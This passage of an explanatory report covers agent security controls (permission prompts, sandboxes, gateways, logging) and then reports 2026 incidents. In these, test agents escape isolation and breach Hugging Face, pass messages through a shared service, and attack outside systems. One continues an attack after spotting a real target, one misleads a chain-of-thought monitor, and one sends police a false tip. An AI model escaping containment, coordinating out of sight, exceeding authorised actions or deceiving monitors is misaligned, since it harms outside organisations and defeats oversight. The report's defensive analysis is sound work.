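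An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a production database, so people may be more careful in real work.

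Anthropic's reviewer model, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the model allowed, so adding human review to the model would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%). In Anthropic's earlier test, the model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared users' own rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to the summary of this 113-participant study in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the users' rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

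Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the work they were doing may explain part of the gap.

### How sandboxes changed the number of requests

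Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor, stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures are self-reported, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor published the number of sessions or explained exactly what it counted, so the figures don't show which sandbox works better.

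If an engineer gets 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, answering them takes about 17 minutes. An 84% reduction in prompts would cut that to under three minutes, and a 40% reduction would cut it to ten. The total time lost may be greater, because the agent also waits until the engineer notices each prompt.

A reviewer model further reduces how often an agent stops to ask a person. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex stopped three times instead of 720. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but early adopters may already have been the most active teams.

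### How long a check takes

A check by ordinary code takes very little time. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers at PayPal. The gateway authenticates callers, applies policy and supplies credentials for calls to models. A separate platform handles tool calls, but the work is similar. In a benchmark of the gateway's core functions, which used a simulated model service rather than live traffic, it added a median of 4 milliseconds per request and at most 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests.

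Policy checks take very little time in prototypes. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports that its decision logic takes less than a microsecond, but fetching stored facts from a database takes between 0.1 and 5 milliseconds. A rule that depends on earlier calls therefore takes longer to check than one that doesn't. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), policy evaluation and audit records added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy. *SafeNom* (2026) measured an average of 0.16 milliseconds per call for policy filters between ordinary microservices, without agents.

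The gateway in *Cartograph* (2026) added about 5 milliseconds. Starting the tool server took about 400 milliseconds and opening the MCP connection about 250, so an operator can save far more time by keeping connections open than by simplifying the rules.

The gateway's design can matter more than all of this. *GatewayBench* (2026) measured average tool-call times from 0.1 to 5.4 seconds across several MCP gateways. Gateways that give the agent one complete list of tools took about 0.6 seconds per call. The slowest, Enkrypt, makes the agent search for tools through the gateway and returns long listings each time. Its average rose from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds as the number of irrelevant tools grew. These times include whatever the call does, not just the security check.

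If an agent makes its calls one after another, the added time is the number of calls multiplied by the time per check:

- With a check of 20 milliseconds, a 50-call task takes 50 × 0.02 = 1 second longer.
- With a check of 2 seconds, which a reviewer model might need, it takes 50 × 2 = 100 seconds longer.

A customer waiting in a chat would notice the second delay, though few people would notice the first. The operator can avoid most of that longer delay by sending only some calls to the reviewer. If fast rules check every call and 7.2% also go to the reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the total delay falls to about 8 seconds. Claude Code similarly skips its reviewer for file reads and edits within the project.

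### Wrongful blocks in long tasks

If a control wrongly blocks a share p of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of n calls runs without a wrongful block is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of p = 1% per call and n = 50 harmless calls per task, only about 60% of tasks run undisturbed (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

| Harmless calls wrongly blocked | 4-call refund | 50-call task | 200-call task |
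|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.4% | 98% | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 99.5% | 98% |

The 0.4% row matches the rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. An operator who wants 95% of 50-call tasks to run undisturbed needs a rate of about 0.1%.

An agent can recover from a wrongful block. Anthropic says the agent usually needs one retry, because it receives the reason for the block and finds another way. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its reviewer's refusals. If 1% of calls were wrongly blocked and the agent recovered from half of those blocks, about 78% of 50-call tasks would have no block that needs a person. OpenAI's Codex figure also covers justified refusals, so the recovery rate for wrongful ones could be different.

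Treating errors as independent is also a simplification. In the airline experiment, one faulty baggage check caused most of the wrongful blocks. If all the errors in the 1% case fell on one task in ten, those tasks would average five wrongful blocks each and the rest would have none. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so clustered errors are more likely to stop the agent.

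### When the checker is down

PayPal's gateway responds differently depending on which component fails.

| Failure | Response of PayPal's gateway |
|---|---|
| The service that decides on access is unavailable | Reject the request |
| The check for sensitive data can't finish | Don't send the request |
| A spending rule produces an error | Refuse if the rule is in force, log if it is on trial |
| New rules fail to load | Keep the last working version |
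| The metrics service is unavailable | Let traffic continue |

Sasidharan and colleagues reason that an access rule that lapses during an outage isn't a rule, while a fault in monitoring shouldn't stop the business. Refusing calls during an outage causes PayPal little disruption because its gateway is rarely down. The company reports 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. A shop whose checker is available 99.9% of the time would refuse refunds for nearly nine hours a year.

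Either choice gives an attacker a reason to overload the checker. Overloading it disables the check if calls still proceed, and halts the service if they don't. For the refund agent, halting the service usually does less harm than a leak.

Keeping the last working rules avoids an outage after a faulty update, but it can also leave an attack unblocked. If the shop discovers an attack and adds a rule forbidding all email, but the update fails to load, the gateway will still permit email. Whoever adds an emergency rule should therefore test that it works.

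### One gateway or many

PayPal built a central gateway because direct connections from each application to each vendor had become unmanageable. Vendor keys were spread across applications, and each application logged and protected its data differently. The security team had no single place to control the traffic. Sasidharan and colleagues also had to migrate without making every team change its software, because hundreds of applications were already in production.

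Local enforcement puts the check closer to what it protects. CISA notes that software on each machine can account for users and applications better than a network device can. But someone has to install and maintain that software on every machine, and some older or specialised devices can't run it. A central gateway takes less work to install and maintain, but every agent depends on it.

CISA recommends managing rules centrally, wherever they take effect. At PayPal, administrators edit the rules in one place, and the system distributes numbered versions to the gateway, which runs in several regions. For a short time after an update, two copies of the gateway may apply different versions, so the log should record the version used for each decision.

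### Broad rules or constant upkeep

According to CISA, small segments limit an attacker's movement but take more work to develop and maintain, while large ones are easier to manage but need more monitoring. Anthropic says its sandbox is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because each new capability must be configured.

Users often avoid this work by writing broad rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which allows nearly everything, because a Python script can run other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff, including one that always allowed a command that starts another Codex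 agent without restrictions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Experience may teach people which actions are safe, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that choosing "always allow" silently widens what the agent may do. Permission given for one task also applies to later ones. Auto mode ignores the broadest "always allow" rules because they would let dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

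PayPal reduced the work each change takes by storing models, prices and restrictions as data that administrators can edit without deploying new software. The system validates each edit and will not start with an invalid configuration. Someone still has to notice when a change is needed.

Rules on an agent's tool calls may need review when the model changes, even if the tools stay the same. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, gives an example from Anthropic, where he is deputy head of security. An agent that helped staff respond to incidents could read logs, draft documents and post in Slack. In November 2025, the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, because no engineer had arrived yet, used its permission to post in Slack to ask another agent to write a fix. A person still reviewed the fix before it went into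 production.

### Full logs or privacy

A complete log helps investigators reconstruct an attack, but it also copies personal data into the log. If the refund agent's log includes every argument and result, it will contain Ben's home address and the text of Anna's complaint. An employee with access to the log could read data that they don't have permission to see in the customer database.

Claude Cowork can send each tool call to a company's monitoring system, with its parameters and the user's identity. Clinton notes that this stream includes prompt content by default, while in Claude Code the operator has to turn that on. He advises companies to settle any privacy questions before they start the stream. PayPal's metrics service produces statistics from copies of the traffic but doesn't store the traffic's content.

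Leaving out the content weakens detection, as Zavrak's experiment showed. The shop could compromise by keeping arguments for a few weeks and tool names, times and decisions for longer. An investigator who discovered a leak after several months would then know that the agent had sent an email but not what the email contained.

Storage is a smaller problem. The prototype in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* produced about ten audit entries per workflow, and its memory use grew by 7.7 MB after 1,000 workflows. The prototype never deleted or exported these entries, so a real deployment would need a schedule for doing so.

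### From observing to enforcing

CISA recommends introducing segments in four phases and repeating them for one part of the organization at a time. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

1. **Identify candidates.** The shop chooses what to segment first. CISA suggests that beginners may prefer something easy and leave the most critical systems until they have more experience. The refund agent is a good start because it has only four tools.
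2. **Identify dependencies.** The shop records the agent's connections and asks staff what is missing. The record might not include a courier's service that the agent needs only for damaged parcels.
3. **Determine the policy.** The shop compares possible segments by their security and upkeep, and consults the people whose work they affect.
4. **Deploy the policy.** The shop first runs it in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them. It then enforces the policy, tells staff that it has done so, and gives them a way to report problems. CISA also advises having a way to undo the change.

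Foundry's audit mode is a permissive mode, and PayPal tests new budgets the same way. A permissive mode gives no protection while it runs and can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. Cursor's developers found that their agent repeatedly tried the same blocked command. They changed the error message to name the restriction and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. The agent then recovered much more often.

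The shop could therefore enforce the policy on a small share of tickets before applying it to all of them. Clinton says Anthropic usually starts with a small group, watches the logs and then expands. It also helps to decide in advance what will end the trial, such as two weeks in which no legitimate call violates the policy. Otherwise the policy may stay in permissive mode indefinitely.

### Why segmentation projects stall

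The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author spent years working with US federal agencies, argues that institutions delay zero trust projects more than technology does. He describes old systems, as well as flat networks that nobody designed for segmentation and in which most machines can reach each other. He also cites tight budgets, a shortage of skilled staff, and departments that defend their own territory. Companies that have bought many others inherit several incompatible identity systems.

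These obstacles reinforce each other. To segment a flat network, someone has to find out which connections each system needs, but the people who built an old system may have left. If a new rule breaks payroll, the affected department has a strong argument against the next rule. For this reason, CISA recommends involving users and system owners from the start.

The author judges that most organizations are still in the first or second of the four stages in CISA's zero trust maturity model. He bases this on experience, not a survey, so it is better evidence for why projects stall than for how many do. Still, he plausibly concludes that many companies are adding agents to networks they haven't finished securing for people.

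### Surveys and usage figures

In 2026, Salerno and colleagues, at universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests and oversee their agents. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and just over half of those surveyed worked in Sweden or Brazil. Participants said how closely they check depends on factors such as trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. What people say they do can differ from what they do, and measuring how often they miss a dangerous request takes an experiment like Anthropic's.

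Usage data avoids this problem but covers only one product at a time. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of requests on Cursor's supported platforms ran in a sandbox. That figure is a share of requests, not companies, and a few large customers could account for many of those requests. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's measures the share of organizations that segment their networks, keep a list of their agents or restrict their tools.

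A survey of organizations could ask about these practices directly, but "yes" could mean very different things:

| Question | What "yes" could hide |
|---|---|
| Do you segment your network? | Two large zones, or rules that only report violations |
| Do you keep a list of your AI agents? | Agents that employees connected without telling anyone |
| Do you restrict your agents' tools? | A rule that allows any Python command |

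Clinton warns that some employees have probably already connected agents without telling the security team, so even an honest respondent may overstate how complete their list of agents is. The sponsor also matters, because a company that sells segmentation benefits from a low adoption figure. Testing whether forbidden connections are blocked and comparing the list with network logs would give a more reliable answer than asking respondents.

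### Flexibility

Practitioners disagree about whether tight segments make agents useless or make them safe enough to deploy. Robert Barton, an engineer at Cisco, told the trade publication IT Brew that there is a "tug-of-war" between the traditional approach of segmenting and sandboxing everything and the flexibility that AI tools need. Some of these tools depend on cloud models that a sandboxed system can't reach. Barton's team has nonetheless recommended segmentation for years. Haugland says that even basic steps in building and testing software can require unexpected privileges, so a simple sandbox breaks the agent's work.

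Drawing on Anthropic's experience, Clinton argues the opposite. By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that staff submitted for review. He says this is safe mainly because the agent works in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and because a person reviews the result. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told IT Brew that nobody can rely on a model to keep data confidential, so companies have to create conditions that prevent a leak. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated approval prompts but whose security and legal concerns ruled out skipping them. Without some other control, such a company might not allow the agent to work unattended.

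Barton's cloud example is an objection to complete isolation but not to an allowlist, because if an agent needs one outside model, the operator can permit that one destination. An allowlist is harder to write when nobody can list the agent's needs in advance. In OpenAI's snapshot, about 93% of a coding agent's actions fitted inside the sandbox and most of the rest were legitimate, so a tight boundary was workable, but only with a way to request exceptions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same principle, under which everyday actions proceed freely and riskier ones stop for review. The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on the reviewer.

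These accounts come from companies that succeeded in deploying agents, and most of those companies also sell agents. A company that gave up on an agent because its network rules were too strict has little reason to publish that, so tight segments probably hinder agents more than the published cases show. They do little to hinder the refund agent, because it needs only its four tools and its model. Its difficult cases, such as returned gifts, depend on which records it may read, so a looser network wouldn't make them easier.

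## What incident reports show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own agents had crossed the boundaries around them and entered other organizations' systems. Nearly all the agents were in tests, and no outsider had planted instructions for them. The reports are therefore better evidence about containment and detection than about prompt injection.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

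Each run had its own container without direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package service that many workloads shared. This boundary failed, and agents reached the public internet. As in the earlier example of ten linked services, the list of an agent's direct connections didn't show how far it could get.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
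| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and cases of forbidden internet access | The messages continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep, a search for open network services | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails under the agents' traffic, and a second alert follows | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and builds a new instance |
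| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after cyber evaluations resume | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI investigates and stops the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face has already replaced | The two companies connect their investigations |

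The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff correctly identified its source and found that agents were using the package service to pass messages, but they underestimated how serious this was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

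Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, though. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, closed the weaknesses it had found, and kept the shared service. About a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were on the internet again. The more serious mistake was probably resuming before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing with the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had noticed them in May.

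Luck also helped OpenAI discover its own role. The alert of 19 July concerned agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the breach. While investigating the alert, staff found the Hugging Face credentials. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

The test contributed to the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange when they were allowed to work longer.

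This finding matters to anyone who writes strict rules, because a strict rule can block a legitimate task and leave the agent with no permitted way to finish it. If the refund agent can't open the gift-giver's record, it should be able to pass Anna's ticket to a clerk and stop. OpenAI's data come from models trained to be persistent and asked to attack things, so a refund agent would probably try much less hard to get around the rule.

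### What OpenAI's current monitoring would have done

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitoring examines each agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out between actions) together with its tool calls. OpenAI also ran its reviewer model, auto-review, on a set of runs from the incident, and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

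Both claims are retrospective and self-reported, and neither includes a false alarm rate. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of the investigation, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI ran the tests of the monitoring and the reviewer itself. It describes the reviewer experiments as preliminary and says that hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor that people have improved after studying an incident should detect that incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect the next one.

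An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June staff received an alert two weeks ahead and let the run continue, so they might have done the same after a page one day ahead.

The auto-review result also might not hold in normal use, where Codex sends the reviewer only the tool calls that need extra permissions. The agents in the incident had legitimate access to the package service, so some of their harmful requests might never have reached the reviewer.

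OpenAI's production setup might have prevented more of the harm than its monitoring would have detected. In a new version of the test, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production system prompt and agent program. This preliminary figure is a large effect for a control that relies on the model's cooperation, but an operator who runs an agent many thousands of times can't treat a small remaining rate as zero.

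### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and changed the rules for its research systems:

- Workloads may contact only approved destinations. High-risk ones have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific purposes.
- Two independent layers of network controls apply to high-risk code, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster.
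- High-risk code runs in virtual machines.
- Separate controls prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary.
- Tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, raise an alert when an agent uses them. Automated probes regularly test whether the controls still work.
- Monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

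The second layer helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. In July, many workloads depended on one service and one shared login, so a weakness there affected all of them. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

OpenAI now expects the teams that receive a page to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Of the changes, this rule for staff best addresses the mistake of 27 June. Like default deny, it requires a reason to let a run continue, whereas staff previously needed a reason to stop one. It also has the same drawback, because each false alarm that staff can't quickly explain will interrupt research. OpenAI is also working on software to end a run when nobody answers the page.

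At those speeds, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's clusters, but it would be too slow to stop the attack in the ticket, because the refund agent can send the customer records seconds after collecting them.

### An open connection at Anthropic's test partner

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

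The tests were meant to run in complete isolation from the internet. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, ran the environment, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the environment connected. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, and neither company checked. A single attempt to contact an outside server before the tests began could have revealed the error.

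Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything, even though in the most serious case the model had gained access to several hundred rows of production data.

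One of the three models stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. An operator shouldn't count a model's own restraint as a control if it fails in most repetitions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that these tests relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's security programme that spring had made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran. Anthropic now asks partners to follow these practices:

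- Tests run without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Someone confirms that the task can be solved. As OpenAI found, agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- The prompt states boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and makes no claims about the environment that might turn out to be false.
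- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

In its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and blocks them before the tool call runs. It then ends the task and alerts a person. Of all the changes at the two companies, this comes closest to what the refund agent needs, because it acts before the email is sent.

### A case that the first search missed

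The July search missed a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test by the same partner. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. The July search had relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts and had missed a set of runs with internet access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much stronger evidence than the first search, though it could still miss an incident that left no such signs.

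Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July.

| Control | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block live actions | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Cyber classifiers from a released model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode, the reviewer in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident |

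In the missed case, the agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The agent's reasoning misled the monitor as well, a shared weakness one would expect when two language models read the same text. This case also worried Anthropic most. OpenAI's monitoring examines the chain of thought too, so this failure is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim, though the two companies' monitors may work quite differently.

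Anthropic also had to correct its interpretation. In July it wrote that the models believed the systems they attacked were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models had said. By then it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. Early incident reports are more reliable about dates and connections than about why an agent acted.

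### The false tip to the police

On 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and then stopped the automated process behind it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

The agent was deliberately given live internet access because its job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The intended limits existed only in its instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

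The list prohibited the five kinds of harm its author had thought of but missed a sixth, which is how such lists usually fail. Under default deny, the agent could not have submitted forms on strangers' websites unless someone had first decided to allow it.

A clearer instruction might not have been enough either. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal, it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A rule outside the model that blocked submissions would have applied regardless of what the model expected.

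### Anthropic cuts off live internet access

Anthropic published these cases on 9 October, along with others in which models had exploited a flaw in a university's server or obtained public data without paying the required fee. It had already responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Previously the restriction had covered only cyber evaluations and some other high-risk ones. The wider restriction will remain until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

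Because of the cut-off, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers often compare models on public web search tests, but these use the live internet by default, so Anthropic can no longer run them internally in their usual form.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* notes that Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped every reported case when the company tested them. Those cases prompted the changes, so the result shows that the tools address known problems, but not what share of new ones they would catch. Anthropic seems to agree, since it has kept internet access off despite the result.

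### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Company discovered it | Delay | Route to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about other activity |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
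| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | A wider review at Anthropic |

In these cases, no live alarm alerted the company to the break-in or the false tip while it was happening. There was time for an alarm to help. The runs behind Anthropic's four cyber incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to react could have ended them early.

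Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards can easily miss rare incidents. Anthropic had generally used automated reviews of this kind for its evaluations. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If reviewers had checked a random tenth of the runs and recognized every problem, they would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). Similarly, a shop that checks a random tenth of its tickets has a 90% chance of missing a single hostile one.

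### Controls that held

Several controls limited the damage, and most of them belonged to other organizations. The Philadelphia police's website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials haven't explained why, so it's hard to say whether the filter would catch another such tip. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. By then the package had been online for about an hour, and 15 systems had run it.

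During the attack on Hugging Face, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal has confirmed that the isolation around that application held. Narrow permissions also helped in one part of the attack. An agent obtained temporary credentials from a Hugging Face worker, but they covered only that worker and its machine, and Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider access.

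All these controls check what a request contains or what its credentials permit. They work the same way whether the sender is a person, a script or an AI agent. The shop's mail provider might also stop a message full of customer records, but the shop can't control how that filter works.

### How far these cases generalize

None of the agents in these reports was doing a business's routine work. In the closest case at Anthropic, a researcher was making ordinary use of Claude Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's paid database without paying. The Claude Cowork file upload described earlier involved a product that customers use. Neither case shows how often a refund agent with four tools goes wrong.

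The models in the cyber incidents also ran without the safeguards of released products, and their task was to break into something. A rate such as six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary agent attacks outside systems on its own initiative. It does not measure the risk for an agent that reads hostile tickets every day, because no attacker was trying to mislead these models. A shop with many customers could receive such a ticket at any time, and its agent would need no unusual persistence to follow the ticket's instructions.

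The number of known cases depends on who looks for them and who publishes what they find. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and OpenAI's disclosure came after Hugging Face had published its own. Two of the organizations that Claude entered didn't notice until Anthropic contacted them. A business that keeps no transcripts of its agents' work couldn't do such a search, so its lack of reported incidents would be very weak evidence that its controls work.
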